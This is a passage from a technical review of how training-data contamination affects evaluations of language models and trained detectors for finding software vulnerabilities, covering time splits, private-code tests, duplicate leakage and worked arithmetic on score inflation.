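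In the fourth study, *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2026) asked three models to make four judgements about each CVE, such as whether attackers were exploiting it and how much damage it could do. They used 12 styles of prompt and ran each three times. On average, the models did better on CVEs published after their cutoffs. The researchers suggest that the models did worse on older CVEs because the training data contained outdated and conflicting reports about them.

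That could happen, since an early report may state that no exploit exists and a later one that attackers are using one. But the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.075), and the p-value is doubtful because its calculation treats the 144 combinations of model, prompt style and judgement as independent observations, although they all used the same 384 CVEs. A different random draw of CVEs could change all 144 results together, and the interval does not account for this.

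The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to training. Older CVEs have had more time to acquire exploits and revised records, so the correct answers may be distributed differently. One of the four judgements, the effect on an organisation's mission, had no public answer because the researchers invented three organisations and set the answers themselves. The three-month gap between the groups, from August to November 2023, only covers the differences between the three models' cutoffs. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the new group starts immediately after the model's 1 November cutoff.

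In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, a review of 23 studies, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite this result as evidence that the effect of a cutoff is unstable and can even reverse. They rely on this one study for the reversal. Their recommendation to order data by time and report each model's cutoff is sound whichever direction the effect takes.

### Benchmarks that keep adding new vulnerabilities

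A tester can use only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training cutoff, but that set becomes outdated when a model with a later cutoff is released.

*SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) presents software that rebuilds the test set. The user enters a cutoff date, and the software downloads newer items from six public sources, including the NVD and GitHub's advisories. It finds each fix commit, extracts the vulnerable and patched functions, and mixes them with safe code. The tester should check that the filter uses the commit date and that the safe code is equally new. If the safe functions come from older projects, a model could separate the two classes partly by how familiar the code is.

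Choosing recent CVEs without checking each model's cutoff is less reliable. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins with recently published flaws, all with CVE numbers from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 63% of 60 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 48%, GPT-5.4 in 47% and the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 in 35%. The flaws should be new to Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose stated cutoff is January 2025. But all four could have been in the training data of this version of Qwen 3.5 if it has the same January 2026 cutoff as the 397-billion-parameter version. It still scored lowest of the six, so any exposure did not put it ahead of the other models. Four flaws are too few to show much more about contamination.

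Refreshing a benchmark also makes scores from different dates hard to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the new items are harder. Running at least one older model on each new version would give a fixed point of comparison.

Another option is to date each finding instead of comparing groups. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) did this with seven models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent received one compiled part of the Windows kernel and tools for reading and debugging it, but had no internet access. It had to find flaws without hints and prove each one with a program that crashed the system.

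To find out which of these flaws already had public fixes, Kim and colleagues compared the tested version of Windows with later security updates. They identified 228 fixes and recorded when each came out, 171 of them after every published model cutoff. They then matched the agents' findings to the fixes, using the release date of a model's weights in place of a stated cutoff where necessary. At most 27 of 248 findings (11%) could reflect exposure to a public update.

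The 11% is an upper limit on what the agents could have remembered, since they may have found some of the 27 without remembering anything. It also assumes that the list of fixes is complete. A language model screened the many changed functions in each update, and if it missed a fix, a matching finding would wrongly count as new. The strongest evidence against memorization is the 146 distinct flaws, across all the experiments, that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. That version had no working fix for them, so the agents can't have been repeating one. This is also better evidence about frontier models than any of the splits above, although the task was finding flaws in compiled programs, not judging functions from a dataset.

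Kim and colleagues compare their benchmark with ten other security benchmarks and mark three of the ten, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and FuzzingBrain-Bench, as having no control for contamination.

A developer may also abandon a benchmark for reasons unrelated to contamination. CyberGym asks agents to reproduce disclosed flaws. According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's test results) because it was saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped using SWE-bench Verified after a search for remembered fixes. Saturation is not evidence that models had seen the answers, but it makes a time split useless, because a model that solves nearly every item from both before and after the cutoff leaves almost no difference to measure.

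## Testing on code that was never published

A time split can't rule out exposure to the vulnerable code itself, but testing on code that a company has never published can. If the source, bug reports and fixes stay inside the company, web crawlers can't collect them, so a model should have had neither exposure to the code nor label exposure. A tester can then compare the model's scores on private and public flaws. But private code differs from public code in other ways, and any of them can change the score.

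### What the two sets must have in common

Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024), in *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, show how much the choice of code matters. They asked two older OpenAI models to predict a randomly chosen token in 10,000 public and 10,000 private functions per language. The private functions came from Microsoft products, and the researchers checked by hand that none of the files were open source. (Private repositories often contain copies of public libraries, so vulnerability testers need the same check.)

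In C#, the model code-davinci-002 was right 71.3% of the time on public code and 71.6% on private code. In C++, its overall accuracy fell from 71.9% on public code to 64.4% on private code, and its accuracy on identifiers, the names programmers choose, fell from 59.0% to 46.2%. The private code was equally unseen in both languages, so lack of exposure alone doesn't explain why only the C++ score fell. Microsoft's C++ may use more unusual names. A tester who had tried only one language would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

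A vulnerability test has to match the language and project style, and three further things:

- **Weakness type.** Code that opens a file without checking its path can look wrong by itself. Spotting a missing permission check requires knowing who should have access.
- **File length.** A random guess finds the one changed method in a file of 10 methods 10% of the time, but only 1% of the time in a file of 100.
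- **Quality of the reference answers.** If researchers cleaned the public answers by hand but took the private ones straight from commits, the model will seem worse on private code.

### Five models on Teamscale

The main comparison of models on public and private vulnerabilities is *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at the Technical University of Munich and CQSE, which sells the code-quality tool Teamscale. They tested five models, all old by late-2026 standards, on public flaws from the CWE-Bench-Java dataset and private flaws from Teamscale's own code.

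| | Public set | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 100 | 35 |
| Source | Many open-source Java projects | One product with 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript |
| Access control flaws | 46, all path traversal | 25, exact types not reported |
| Injection flaws | 54 (command injection, cross-site scripting, code injection) | 10, exact types not reported |
| Reference answer | Methods changed by the public fix | Methods changed by the company's fix |

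Each prompt contained the full vulnerable version of every file that the fix later changed. The model had to list the vulnerabilities and the methods that needed fixing. In CVE-2018-1002201, for example, extracting a malicious archive could write files outside the target folder. The developers fixed this by adding a check to the `process` method in `ZipUtil.java`.

The model gets credit for finding this flaw if any vulnerability on its list includes `process`. Every listed vulnerability that includes none of the changed methods counts as a false alarm. If the model lists two vulnerabilities and only one includes `process`, it has one correct finding and one false alarm.

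In this table, the first figure is for the public set and the second for the private one:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, access control | F1, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% → 22% | 75% → 40% | 0.57 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% → 26% | 74% → 57% | 0.51 → 0.35 | 0.54 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 67% → 45% | 76% → 57% | 0.71 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.45 | 0.63 → 0.67 |
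| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% → 43% | 42% → 26% | 0.51 → 0.32 | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.46 → 0.15 |
| o3-mini | 62% → 36% | 68% → 46% | 0.65 → 0.40 | 0.69 → 0.39 | 0.62 → 0.43 |
| Average | 56% → 34% | 67% → 45% | 0.59 → 0.37 | 0.63 → 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.39 |

All five models did worse on Teamscale overall. The drop in precision was statistically significant for all but Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the drops in recall and F1 were each significant for three models.

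### Whether contamination explains the drop

Dozono and colleagues call these results "strong evidence" that contamination inflates scores, but warn that Teamscale may be an outlier. The significance tests can show that the models performed differently on the two sets, but not why.

The different proportions of access control and injection flaws in the two sets do not cause the gap in recall. If the public set had the same proportions as the private one, its average recall would rise from 67% to about 69%, which would widen the gap slightly.

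The types of flaw within each group are a bigger problem. Every public access control flaw is a path traversal, whereas the private ones could include missing permission checks or other flaws that are harder to see in a few files. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, because its F1 fell by 35 points on access control but rose by 4 on injection, even though the public injection flaws were just as exposed as the public path traversals. But there are only 10 private injection flaws, so each one changes recall by 10 points, which makes this pattern weak evidence too.

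All five models did worse, but they all judged the same 35 flaws, so this could happen simply because Teamscale's flaws are unusually hard. The small samples also make the size of each drop uncertain. GPT-4o's recall fell by 19 points (95% interval about 0 to 37) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 35 points (17 to 53). These intervals are too narrow for conclusions about private code in general, because they are calculated as if the 35 flaws came from unrelated projects rather than one product.

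File length may have made the public set easier. Dozono and colleagues dropped 20 public projects for technical reasons, such as files too large for a model's input limit or an incomplete commit history. They don't report file lengths for either set. The models raised more false alarms per flaw on Teamscale. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.7, judging by its precision and recall. Longer files could explain this. So could real flaws that CQSE hadn't fixed yet, because the scoring counts reports of them as false alarms.

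The reference answers also include only the method the developers changed, even though a fix in either method can sometimes work when one calls the other. This lowers scores on both sets, and it would lower them more on Teamscale if its code offers more places for a fix. On the public set, memorization could help most in these cases, because a model that has memorized the fix can name the method the developers chose.

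The answers for the public set may also be cleaner. The *CWE-Bench-Java* dataset card describes a list of only the methods considered central to each fix, many of them checked by hand. Dozono and colleagues define the answer as every method the fix commits changed, and don't say whether they used this list for the public set.

Contamination may well account for part of the 22-point drop in F1, but the study can't show how much. The effect could even be larger than 22 points, because if the private flaws were easier to detect, they would have hidden some of it.

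It would also help to run a conventional static analyser, which looks for flaws with fixed rules, on both sets. If the analyser also does much worse on Teamscale, the private flaws are probably harder. Another useful test would be to give the models only the file paths and method names. A model that still named `process` in `ZipUtil.java` might be remembering the fix or guessing from the names, and the same test on Teamscale would show how well guessing works.

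### The time split in the same study

Dozono and colleagues also split the public set by the year of the CVE record, with 81 flaws from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. The last column repeats the recall on Teamscale for comparison.

| Model | Training cutoff | F1, before 2023 → from 2023 | Recall, before 2023 | Recall, from 2023 | Recall, Teamscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 → 0.56 | 80% | 58% | 57% |
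| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 73% | 47% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 → 0.47 | 42% | 42% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 → 0.48 | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 → 0.46 | 75% | 68% | 57% |

The study says that the newer fixes and CVE reports "were published after the models' knowledge cutoff date", but its own dates contradict this. Of the 19 CVEs, 18 are from 2023, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cutoff, and only one is from 2024. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer group probably contains no unseen fixes, because *LLM-Assisted Static Analysis for Detecting Security Vulnerabilities* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) had already described the 120-flaw dataset in May 2024.

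Even for GPT-4o and o3-mini, most of the newer group may predate the training cutoff. If the 18 CVEs from 2023 were spread evenly over the year, about 14 would have appeared before the October cutoff, leaving about five after it. Some of those five may also have had public fixes before the cutoff, since fixes usually come before CVE records.

The split therefore mostly compares flaws that had long been public with flaws that had been public for less time. Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive and suggest that a cutoff may reduce contamination without eliminating it. Too few flaws came after the cutoffs to test that suggestion. Three of the 15 comparisons were statistically significant, but the lowest p-value was 0.029, so none would remain significant after the simplest correction for multiple comparisons.

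One pattern does fit contamination. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which have the earliest cutoffs, had almost the same recall on the newer public flaws as on Teamscale, while the two Claude models, which have later cutoffs, did better on the newer public flaws. But Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better on them, although its cutoff was only a month later than GPT-4o's, and a single flaw in the newer group changes recall by 5 points.

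The dataset card lists publication dates and fix commits, so anyone could redo the split with the correct date for each model, as Szolnoki and Antal do in JavaVulBench. The new split would probably confirm that the newer group is too small.

### Writing new flaws

A tester without access to private code can write new flaws instead. A flaw written after the model's training cutoff can't have a fix or advisory in the training data. The tester also knows exactly which lines are wrong and can write a matching safe version. The tester can add these flaws to the projects that supplied the public ones, which matches language, style and file length much more closely than a comparison with Teamscale can.

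Flaws written for an evaluation are less realistic than those found in real software. People tend to write flaws that are easy to think of and explain, and these are often short and contained in one function. Real flaws have usually survived code review, sometimes because they depend on several distant parts of a program. An inserted flaw may also stand out because its style differs from the code around it. A model may therefore do better on new flaws than on public ones just because the new flaws are easier, which could hide any effect of contamination.

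Synthetic flaws are useful against contamination only if they are new and unlabelled. Juliet, a synthetic collection from NIST, covers 112 weakness types in its Java version, but anyone can download it. The description of one case in *Juliet Java 1.3 Test suite #111* names the weakness and labels the dangerous parts "BadSource" and "BadSink". If a tester left such labels in the prompt, the model could answer without analysing the code.

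Automatic variation can produce many test items from a few examples. *SECODEPLT* starts from manually checked examples and changes each one while trying to preserve its security properties. Variants of one example are closely related, so a tester should base uncertainty estimates on the number of original examples, not the number of variants. If the originals are public, a model may also have memorized their flaws, as it may have with the flaws transplanted in PatchBench.

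### Sending private code to a provider

Testing a commercial model means sending the private code to its provider. This can spoil later tests, though not the current one, since the model has already been trained. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues point out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) that companies use people's interactions with their models to improve those models, so test data sent to one model can end up in the training data of its successor.

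Scoring the responses locally keeps the reference answers away from the provider, but the provider still receives the code and the model's response, which may correctly identify the flaw. Dozono and colleagues used only providers that had contracts with CQSE. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that contracts alone can't fully remove the confidentiality risk. Running an open-weight model on the tester's own computer removes that risk but excludes the leading commercial models. Testers who need those models should record which providers received each item, and stop treating it as unseen by those providers' later models unless they can rule out its use in training.

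Dozono and colleagues keep the Teamscale flaws unpublished and offer them only to individual research groups, which protects the data but makes the results harder to check. *Proof, Not Promises*, by the payments company Block, argues that a vendor's benchmark is not enough evidence by itself if outsiders can't inspect the code. It recommends testing scanners on flaws for which the tester controls the answer key.

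### Newer private and held-out sets

Several newer test sets use material described as private, internal or undisclosed, but not all of these terms mean the code was never published. The *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks built from internal vulnerability cases at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, with identifying details removed. This resembles the Teamscale approach, but the tasks test whether models write secure code, not whether they find flaws.

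depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) presents a security company's benchmark with 910 vulnerabilities in 253 tasks. The company keeps the tasks private but built them from publicly disclosed flaws in open-source projects, so models may have been trained on the code, the fixes and the advisories. It removed tasks in which an agent cited a CVE number or named the flaw without opening the file that caused it. That catches only obvious recall, since an agent can remember a flaw and still open the file. For part of the benchmark, researchers also reviewed unexpected findings from early runs to see whether they were real flaws. The same review of the Teamscale results would show how many of the false alarms were real.

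*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated attacks on computer systems, includes 208 public CVEs and 83 flaws that are undisclosed or have no CVE number. Depending on the model, between 94 and 219 of the 291 flaws were undisclosed, had no CVE number or appeared after the model's training cutoff. *PentestEval* argues that prior exposure alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But for the model with only 94 such flaws, about two-thirds of the benchmark was public CVEs from before its cutoff. Flaws without a CVE number may also have been described publicly. Measuring how much exposure raised a model's scores requires comparing its scores on public CVEs from before its cutoff with its scores on the other flaws, not just counting the flaws in each group.

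*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, uses flaws that had no public advisory or fix at the time of the test. Seven agent systems, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, had to exploit and repair flaws in five software environments, one of them built around a protocol variant that the researchers made. Average scores by environment ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 for attacks and from 0 to 0.50 for repairs. By contrast, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96% of attacks and 85% of repairs on 209 publicly disclosed memory flaws.

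This gap doesn't measure contamination. The models tested on the disclosed flaws differed from those in the seven systems, and the undisclosed tasks gave partial credit while the disclosed ones were pass or fail. Heldt and colleagues say that the comparison can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of difficulty, choice of system and scoring. They add that the lack of a public solution doesn't prove that a flaw was absent from the training data. The vulnerable code itself may have been public.

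## Comparing prompted models with trained detectors fairly

A company deciding whether to prompt a general model or train its own detector to scan its code can still make an unfair comparison when it runs both on the same vulnerability dataset. If the dataset is contaminated for only one system, some of the winner's lead may come from exposure rather than skill at finding flaws.

### Different systems, different exposure

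A prompted model can benefit from having seen the tested CVE fixes in pretraining, while a detector trained from scratch can benefit only from leakage between its training and test splits. A recent general model fine-tuned on vulnerability labels can benefit from both.

*Security Vulnerability Detection with Multitask Self-Instructed Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) presents MSIVD, which may have had both advantages. MSIVD combines a language model, fine-tuned on vulnerable functions and explanations of their flaws, with a network that processes the program's structure. Its F1 was 0.92 on Big-Vul but 0.48 on vulnerabilities from after January 2023, the base model's training cutoff. Yang and colleagues write that recent models have seen or memorized the held-out parts of older datasets. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but the newer data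 came from a different collection, and duplicates within Big-Vul could have raised the older score without any effect from pretraining. Extra exposure also doesn't always help, since Zibaeirad and Vieira found that it gave their fine-tuned variants no consistent advantage.

Wrong labels can favour the trained detector even if neither system has memorized anything. A detector trained on Big-Vul can learn to flag functions that a fix changed but that were not vulnerable, and this is scored as correct because the test set contains the same kind of labelling error. A prompted model that correctly calls those functions safe is marked wrong.

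### Copies across the split

Ding and colleagues measured the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset's test set that also appear in its training set, ignoring spaces and line breaks. It was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in Devign. DiverseVul's creators had already removed exact copies, but their check missed copies with different spacing.

A random split can also leak in less obvious ways. It may put the patched version of a function in the training set and the vulnerable version in the test set. When one commit fixes the same mistake in several functions, the split may also put some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set.

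PrimeVul's split avoids these problems. After removing duplicates, Ding and colleagues sorted the functions by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. They kept all functions from the same commit in the same set. A detector is therefore tested on newer code than it was trained on, as it would be in use.

But the split does not keep test examples out of pretraining data. A comparison on PrimeVul can therefore be contaminated for a prompted model with a recent training cutoff even when it is clean for the trained detector.

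The largest measured effect of duplicates comes from vulnerability repair. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) examined VulRepair, a model that writes fixes. Its dataset merges Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which share many records. Yadav and Wilson became suspicious when the model made repairs that required information found only in the corrected code. After they removed duplicates within each split, 796 of the 1,615 test samples (49%) were also in the training data.

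Yadav and Wilson then removed the shared samples from the training set in one experiment and from the test set in another, and retrained four models. The table shows how often each model's output exactly matched the developers' fix, averaged over six training runs.

| Model | With duplicates | Shared samples removed from training | Shared samples removed from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 8.9% | 13.2% |
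| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.8% |

The duplicates raised the models' scores and hid a difference between them. UniXcoder did about as well as VulRepair on the original data, but VulRepair matched nearly twice as many fixes as UniXcoder when the training data contained no test samples. The effect on detection is probably smaller, because memorization helps more with reproducing a whole fix than with giving a yes-or-no verdict.

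Some duplicates were hard to find. When Yadav and Wilson ignored the weakness type attached to each sample, the number of samples shared between the parts rose from 796 to 923. In a related repair dataset, 511 test entries also appeared in a corpus of ordinary bug fixes that researchers had used for an earlier stage of training, so checking only the final training set would have missed them.

### How much exposure can add

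For accuracy, the inflation is a simple product:

inflation = e × g

Here e is the share of test items that were exposed, and g is the gain in accuracy on those items. If 30% of the items are exposed and exposure raises accuracy on them from 60% to 80%, the inflation is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. A model that would have scored 60% on the test without exposure therefore scores 66%.

A tester normally sees only the 66%. But if a corpus search or the dates put a limit on e, the tester can work out the worst case, in which the model owes every exposed item to memory and gets them all right. With A for the observed accuracy, and assuming that exposed and unexposed items are equally hard:

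lowest possible clean accuracy = (A − e) / (1 − e) = (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.70 ≈ 51%

If a prompted model scores 66% and a trained detector with no exposure scores 55%, contamination could account for the entire 11-point lead. But if at most 10% of the items are exposed, the prompted model would score at least 62% without contamination and would still lead.

The VulRepair results show how large the gain from training on test samples can be. The model matched 40.4% of all test fixes, about 49% of which were also in its training data. If it matched 13.2% of the fixes it had not trained on, it must have matched roughly 68% of the ones it had. That is a gain of about 55 points on those fixes, or 27 points overall. These estimates are approximate because the 13.2% comes from a retrained model.

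The product also applies to recall if e counts only the vulnerable functions. Exact copies of 12.7% of Big-Vul's vulnerable test functions can therefore add at most 12.7 points to recall. That is too little to explain why StarCoder2 7B, after fine-tuning on Big-Vul's training set, had an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul but only 3% on PrimeVul. Fine-tuning on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul F1 to 18%. Label errors and other differences between the datasets must matter too, along with any subtler leakage.

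F1 does not follow the product exactly, because its value depends on which answers improve. In terms of counts, it is:

F1 = 2 × flaws found / (2 × flaws found + false alarms + flaws missed)

Suppose a model is tested on 100 vulnerable and 900 safe functions, and it finds 50 flaws and raises 90 false alarms. Its F1 is 100/240, or 0.417. If the model had gotten ten of its wrong answers right from memory, accuracy would rise from 86% to 87% whichever ten they were. But F1 would rise to 0.480 if all ten were missed flaws, and only to 0.435 if all ten were false alarms.

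Both e and g can differ between models, so contamination can change a ranking. *BenchChecker* (2026) describes an attempt to correct the leaderboards of two bug-fixing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. On tasks of medium difficulty, removing the samples judged contaminated lowered the success rates of the top ten entries by more than 20% of their original values. The reduction shrank from 40% for entries from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Contamination is judged from the models' output. If solved tasks are flagged at a higher rate than unsolved ones, removing the flagged tasks would lower the success rates even if no model had memorized anything.

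### Leaking the test set on purpose

Evertz and colleagues directly measured how exposure affects detection. They split Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul each into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model, as a baseline. For each dataset they then trained five more models for ten epochs (passes through the data), adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data.

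Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as more test items were added. If F1 behaved like accuracy and only the leaked items improved, their score would have risen by 0.40 to 0.55. More training data can hardly explain the first increase, because 20% of the test set is only 4% of the dataset. A separate score for the 80% of test items that had not leaked would show whether they improved too, but the published curves cover the whole test set.

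The experiment is a good measure of what split leakage can do to a trained detector. It says much less about a prompted model, whose exposure is usually of another sort:

| | Leakage experiment | Typical exposure in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over each item | Ten | Often one, but more for widely copied code |
| Label | Attached to every function | Missing, or in a separate text |
| What training rewards | Giving the correct label | Predicting the next piece of text |
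| Test items as a share of the training data | 6% to 25% | A minute fraction |
| Training afterwards | Little or none on other data | Often a great deal |

Training once on an unlabelled function does not directly teach a model to call it vulnerable, whereas training in the experiment adjusted the model's weights ten times towards the correct test answer.

This does not make 0.08 to 0.11 an upper limit for prompted models, which are far larger than CodeT5+ and may remember more from a single pass. A famous flaw can also appear in thousands of pages. Evertz and colleagues call their results "illustrative lower bounds" and warn against reading them as general effect sizes. The warning is sensible for split leakage, but the experiment does not show that the figures are a lower bound for pretraining contamination.

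A closer imitation would train an open model once on the raw code of half the test items, mixed into a large amount of other text, and then prompt it with both halves. A second version could add the advisories. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) recommends first checking that the model is clean and then contaminating it in several ways, since results from one method may not carry over to others.

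### When a contaminated score is an upper bound

If exposure to public CVE fixes could only raise a prompted model's score, the model's score on an old benchmark would be an upper bound on its score without exposure. A clean detector that outscored a possibly contaminated model would then keep its lead even if the contamination were removed.

The argument fails when labels are wrong. At the error rate found in the manual check, only 25 of every 100 functions that Big-Vul labels vulnerable really are. Suppose that, on 100 such functions, a model with no exposure to the fixes flags 80% of the 25 real flaws and 40% of the 75 mislabelled functions. The benchmark counts 20 + 30 = 50 of its answers as correct. A second model has memorized the true fixes and flags only the 25 real flaws. The benchmark counts 25 of its answers as correct, although all 100 are.

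In this case, contamination makes all the model's answers correct but halves its score. If the model had memorized the dataset's rows instead of the fixes, it would have scored 100. Contamination can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which text the model remembers. Seeing only the vulnerable code in pretraining can also lower a score if it makes the flawed version look normal to the model.

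The score also depends on the prompt. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave each model eight kinds of prompt in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, with and without solved examples and descriptions of the code's structure. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and the share of safe functions it labels safe) ranged from 34% to 61%. A model with a poor prompt may score much lower on contaminated code than it would on unseen code with a better prompt.

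So the term "upper bound" is justified only if the labels are accurate, exposure does not make flawed code look safer, and the claim is limited to the prompt tested. Even without a strict bound, a poor result on exposed material can be informative. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning*, prompted models to predict severity scores for code from Big-Vul, whose scores have been public since 2020. The best result, from GPT-4o-mini, was a mean squared error of 3.08, while always guessing the average score would have given about 3.2. If the model had memorized any of the scores, they improved its predictions very little.

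### Both kinds of system on later vulnerabilities

Two studies have tested trained detectors and prompted models on vulnerabilities from after their training data, but both report scores on earlier vulnerabilities only for the trained detectors.

In RevisitVD, Li and colleagues trained five small code models on PrimeVul and tested them on two sets. The older set has 23,144 PrimeVul functions, the newest of each weakness type. The newer set has 25,536 functions, 646 of them vulnerable, from commits made between October 2023 and October 2024. Average balanced accuracy was 74.4% on the older set and 68.5% on the newer one. PDBERT, the best model, fell from 78.3% to 71.3%.

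Li and colleagues attribute the fall to weak generalisation, but the labels changed as well. PrimeVul uses the narrower labelling rules described earlier, while the newer set labels every function that a fix changed as vulnerable. On average, the models found 75% of the older flaws, wrongly flagged 26.5% of the older safe functions, and found 58% of the newer flaws. Suppose that only 60% of the newer "vulnerable" labels are right, as in DiverseVul, and that the models are exactly as good as before. Their measured recall would be:

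0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 26.5% ≈ 56%

Label errors could therefore account for the whole fall in recall.

On the newer set, the fine-tuned models averaged about 14 points higher than the prompted ones. Some models appear in both groups, which allows an unusually fair comparison because the pretraining data is the same. The table shows balanced accuracy, using the best of the eight prompts for each model.

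| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 49.9% | 69.5% |

Choosing the best prompt on the test data favours the prompted models, but they still did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. The best commercial model on the full set, GPT-4o mini, reached 62.7%. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini only on commits from July 2024 onwards because of its later cutoff. It did better than GPT-4o mini but worse than most of the fine-tuned models. These results are good evidence that training on labels helped these models, all of which are well behind the frontier of late 2026. They do not show whether contamination had favoured prompted models on older benchmarks, because Li and colleagues did not run the prompted models on the older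 set.

*From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) introduces VentiVul, a newer test set covering 200 CVEs disclosed from May 2025 onwards, half in Linux and half in Chromium. It has 263 vulnerable–patched pairs and, including unrelated functions from the same files, 13,326 functions in total. Lu and Lagaisse tested two kinds of detector, LineVul and ReVeal, after training each on several older datasets.

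Some of the large fall in F1 is expected because only about 2% of VentiVul's functions are vulnerable, compared with 6% in the paper's version of Big-Vul and 46% in Devign. The third column below shows each detector's estimated F1 on VentiVul if its recall and false-alarm rate had not changed.

| Detector and training data | F1 on the older test set | F1 expected from the new class balance | F1 on VentiVul |
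|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul, Big-Vul | 91.0% | about 88% | 6.9% |
| ReVeal, Big-Vul | 23.6% | about 11% | 8.7% |
| LineVul, Devign | 60.1% | about 8% | 3.9% |
| ReVeal, Devign | 63.8% | about 4% | 3.9% |

Class balance explains most of the fall for three of the four. LineVul trained on Big-Vul is the exception, but the age of the vulnerabilities is probably not the main reason for its fall. The same detector had an F1 of 2% on Devign and 13% on ICVul, another collection of older flaws, so what it learned from Big-Vul hardly transferred to other datasets. Exact duplicates are an unlikely cause, since Lu and Lagaisse removed them.

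They also prompted four open-weight models, all released before May 2025: Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small 24B. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.8% to 5.4%, depending on the model and prompt, with unusable responses counted as errors. A program that always answers "vulnerable" would score 3.9%.

The best trained detector classified both versions correctly in 5.3% of the vulnerable–patched pairs, and the best prompted model did so in 5.8%. Random guessing would achieve 25%, and the systems did worse because they usually gave both versions the same label. These scores are too low to establish which approach is better.

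### A two-by-two comparison

The missing measurement is a score for each system in each period. Here is an invented example with accuracy in percent:

| | Before the prompted model's cutoff | After it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Trained detector | 68 | 63 | 5 |
| Lead of the prompted model | +2 | −3 | |

The prompted model scores higher than the detector on the older items but lower on the newer ones, so a tester who used only one set would choose differently depending on which set it was. The newer scores are the better guide for scanning new code, whatever caused the reversal.

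The prompted model also lost more than the detector:

extra drop = (70 − 60) − (68 − 63) = 5 points

Attributing those 5 points to contamination takes several assumptions:

- The newer items are harder for both systems by the same number of points. If many of the newer flaws depend on distant code, for example, one system may cope better than the other.
- The detector's older score contains no leakage. If duplicates had added 3 points to its 68, its real drop would be 2 and the extra drop 8.
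- The detector has not gone out of date. Its training data ends before the newer period, so unfamiliar libraries may hurt it more than they hurt the prompted model. If that cost it 3 points, the extra drop would again be 8.
- Nobody tuned the prompt on the older items. If picking the best of several prompts had added 2 points to the 70, only 3 points would remain to explain.
- The labels are equally accurate in both periods, and any remaining errors affect both systems alike.
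- The prompted model was not exposed to the newer fixes or labels, and the detector's base model was exposed to neither period's.

Chance can also produce an apparent extra drop. With 500 items in each period, the 95% interval for the extra drop is about ±8 points if the four scores are independent. Narrowing it to ±5 would take about 1,400 items in each period. The two systems are tested on the same functions and will often fail on the same ones, which makes the interval narrower. The best way to account for this is to calculate the interval by resampling whole CVEs, keeping both systems' verdicts together.

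### Running and reporting the comparison

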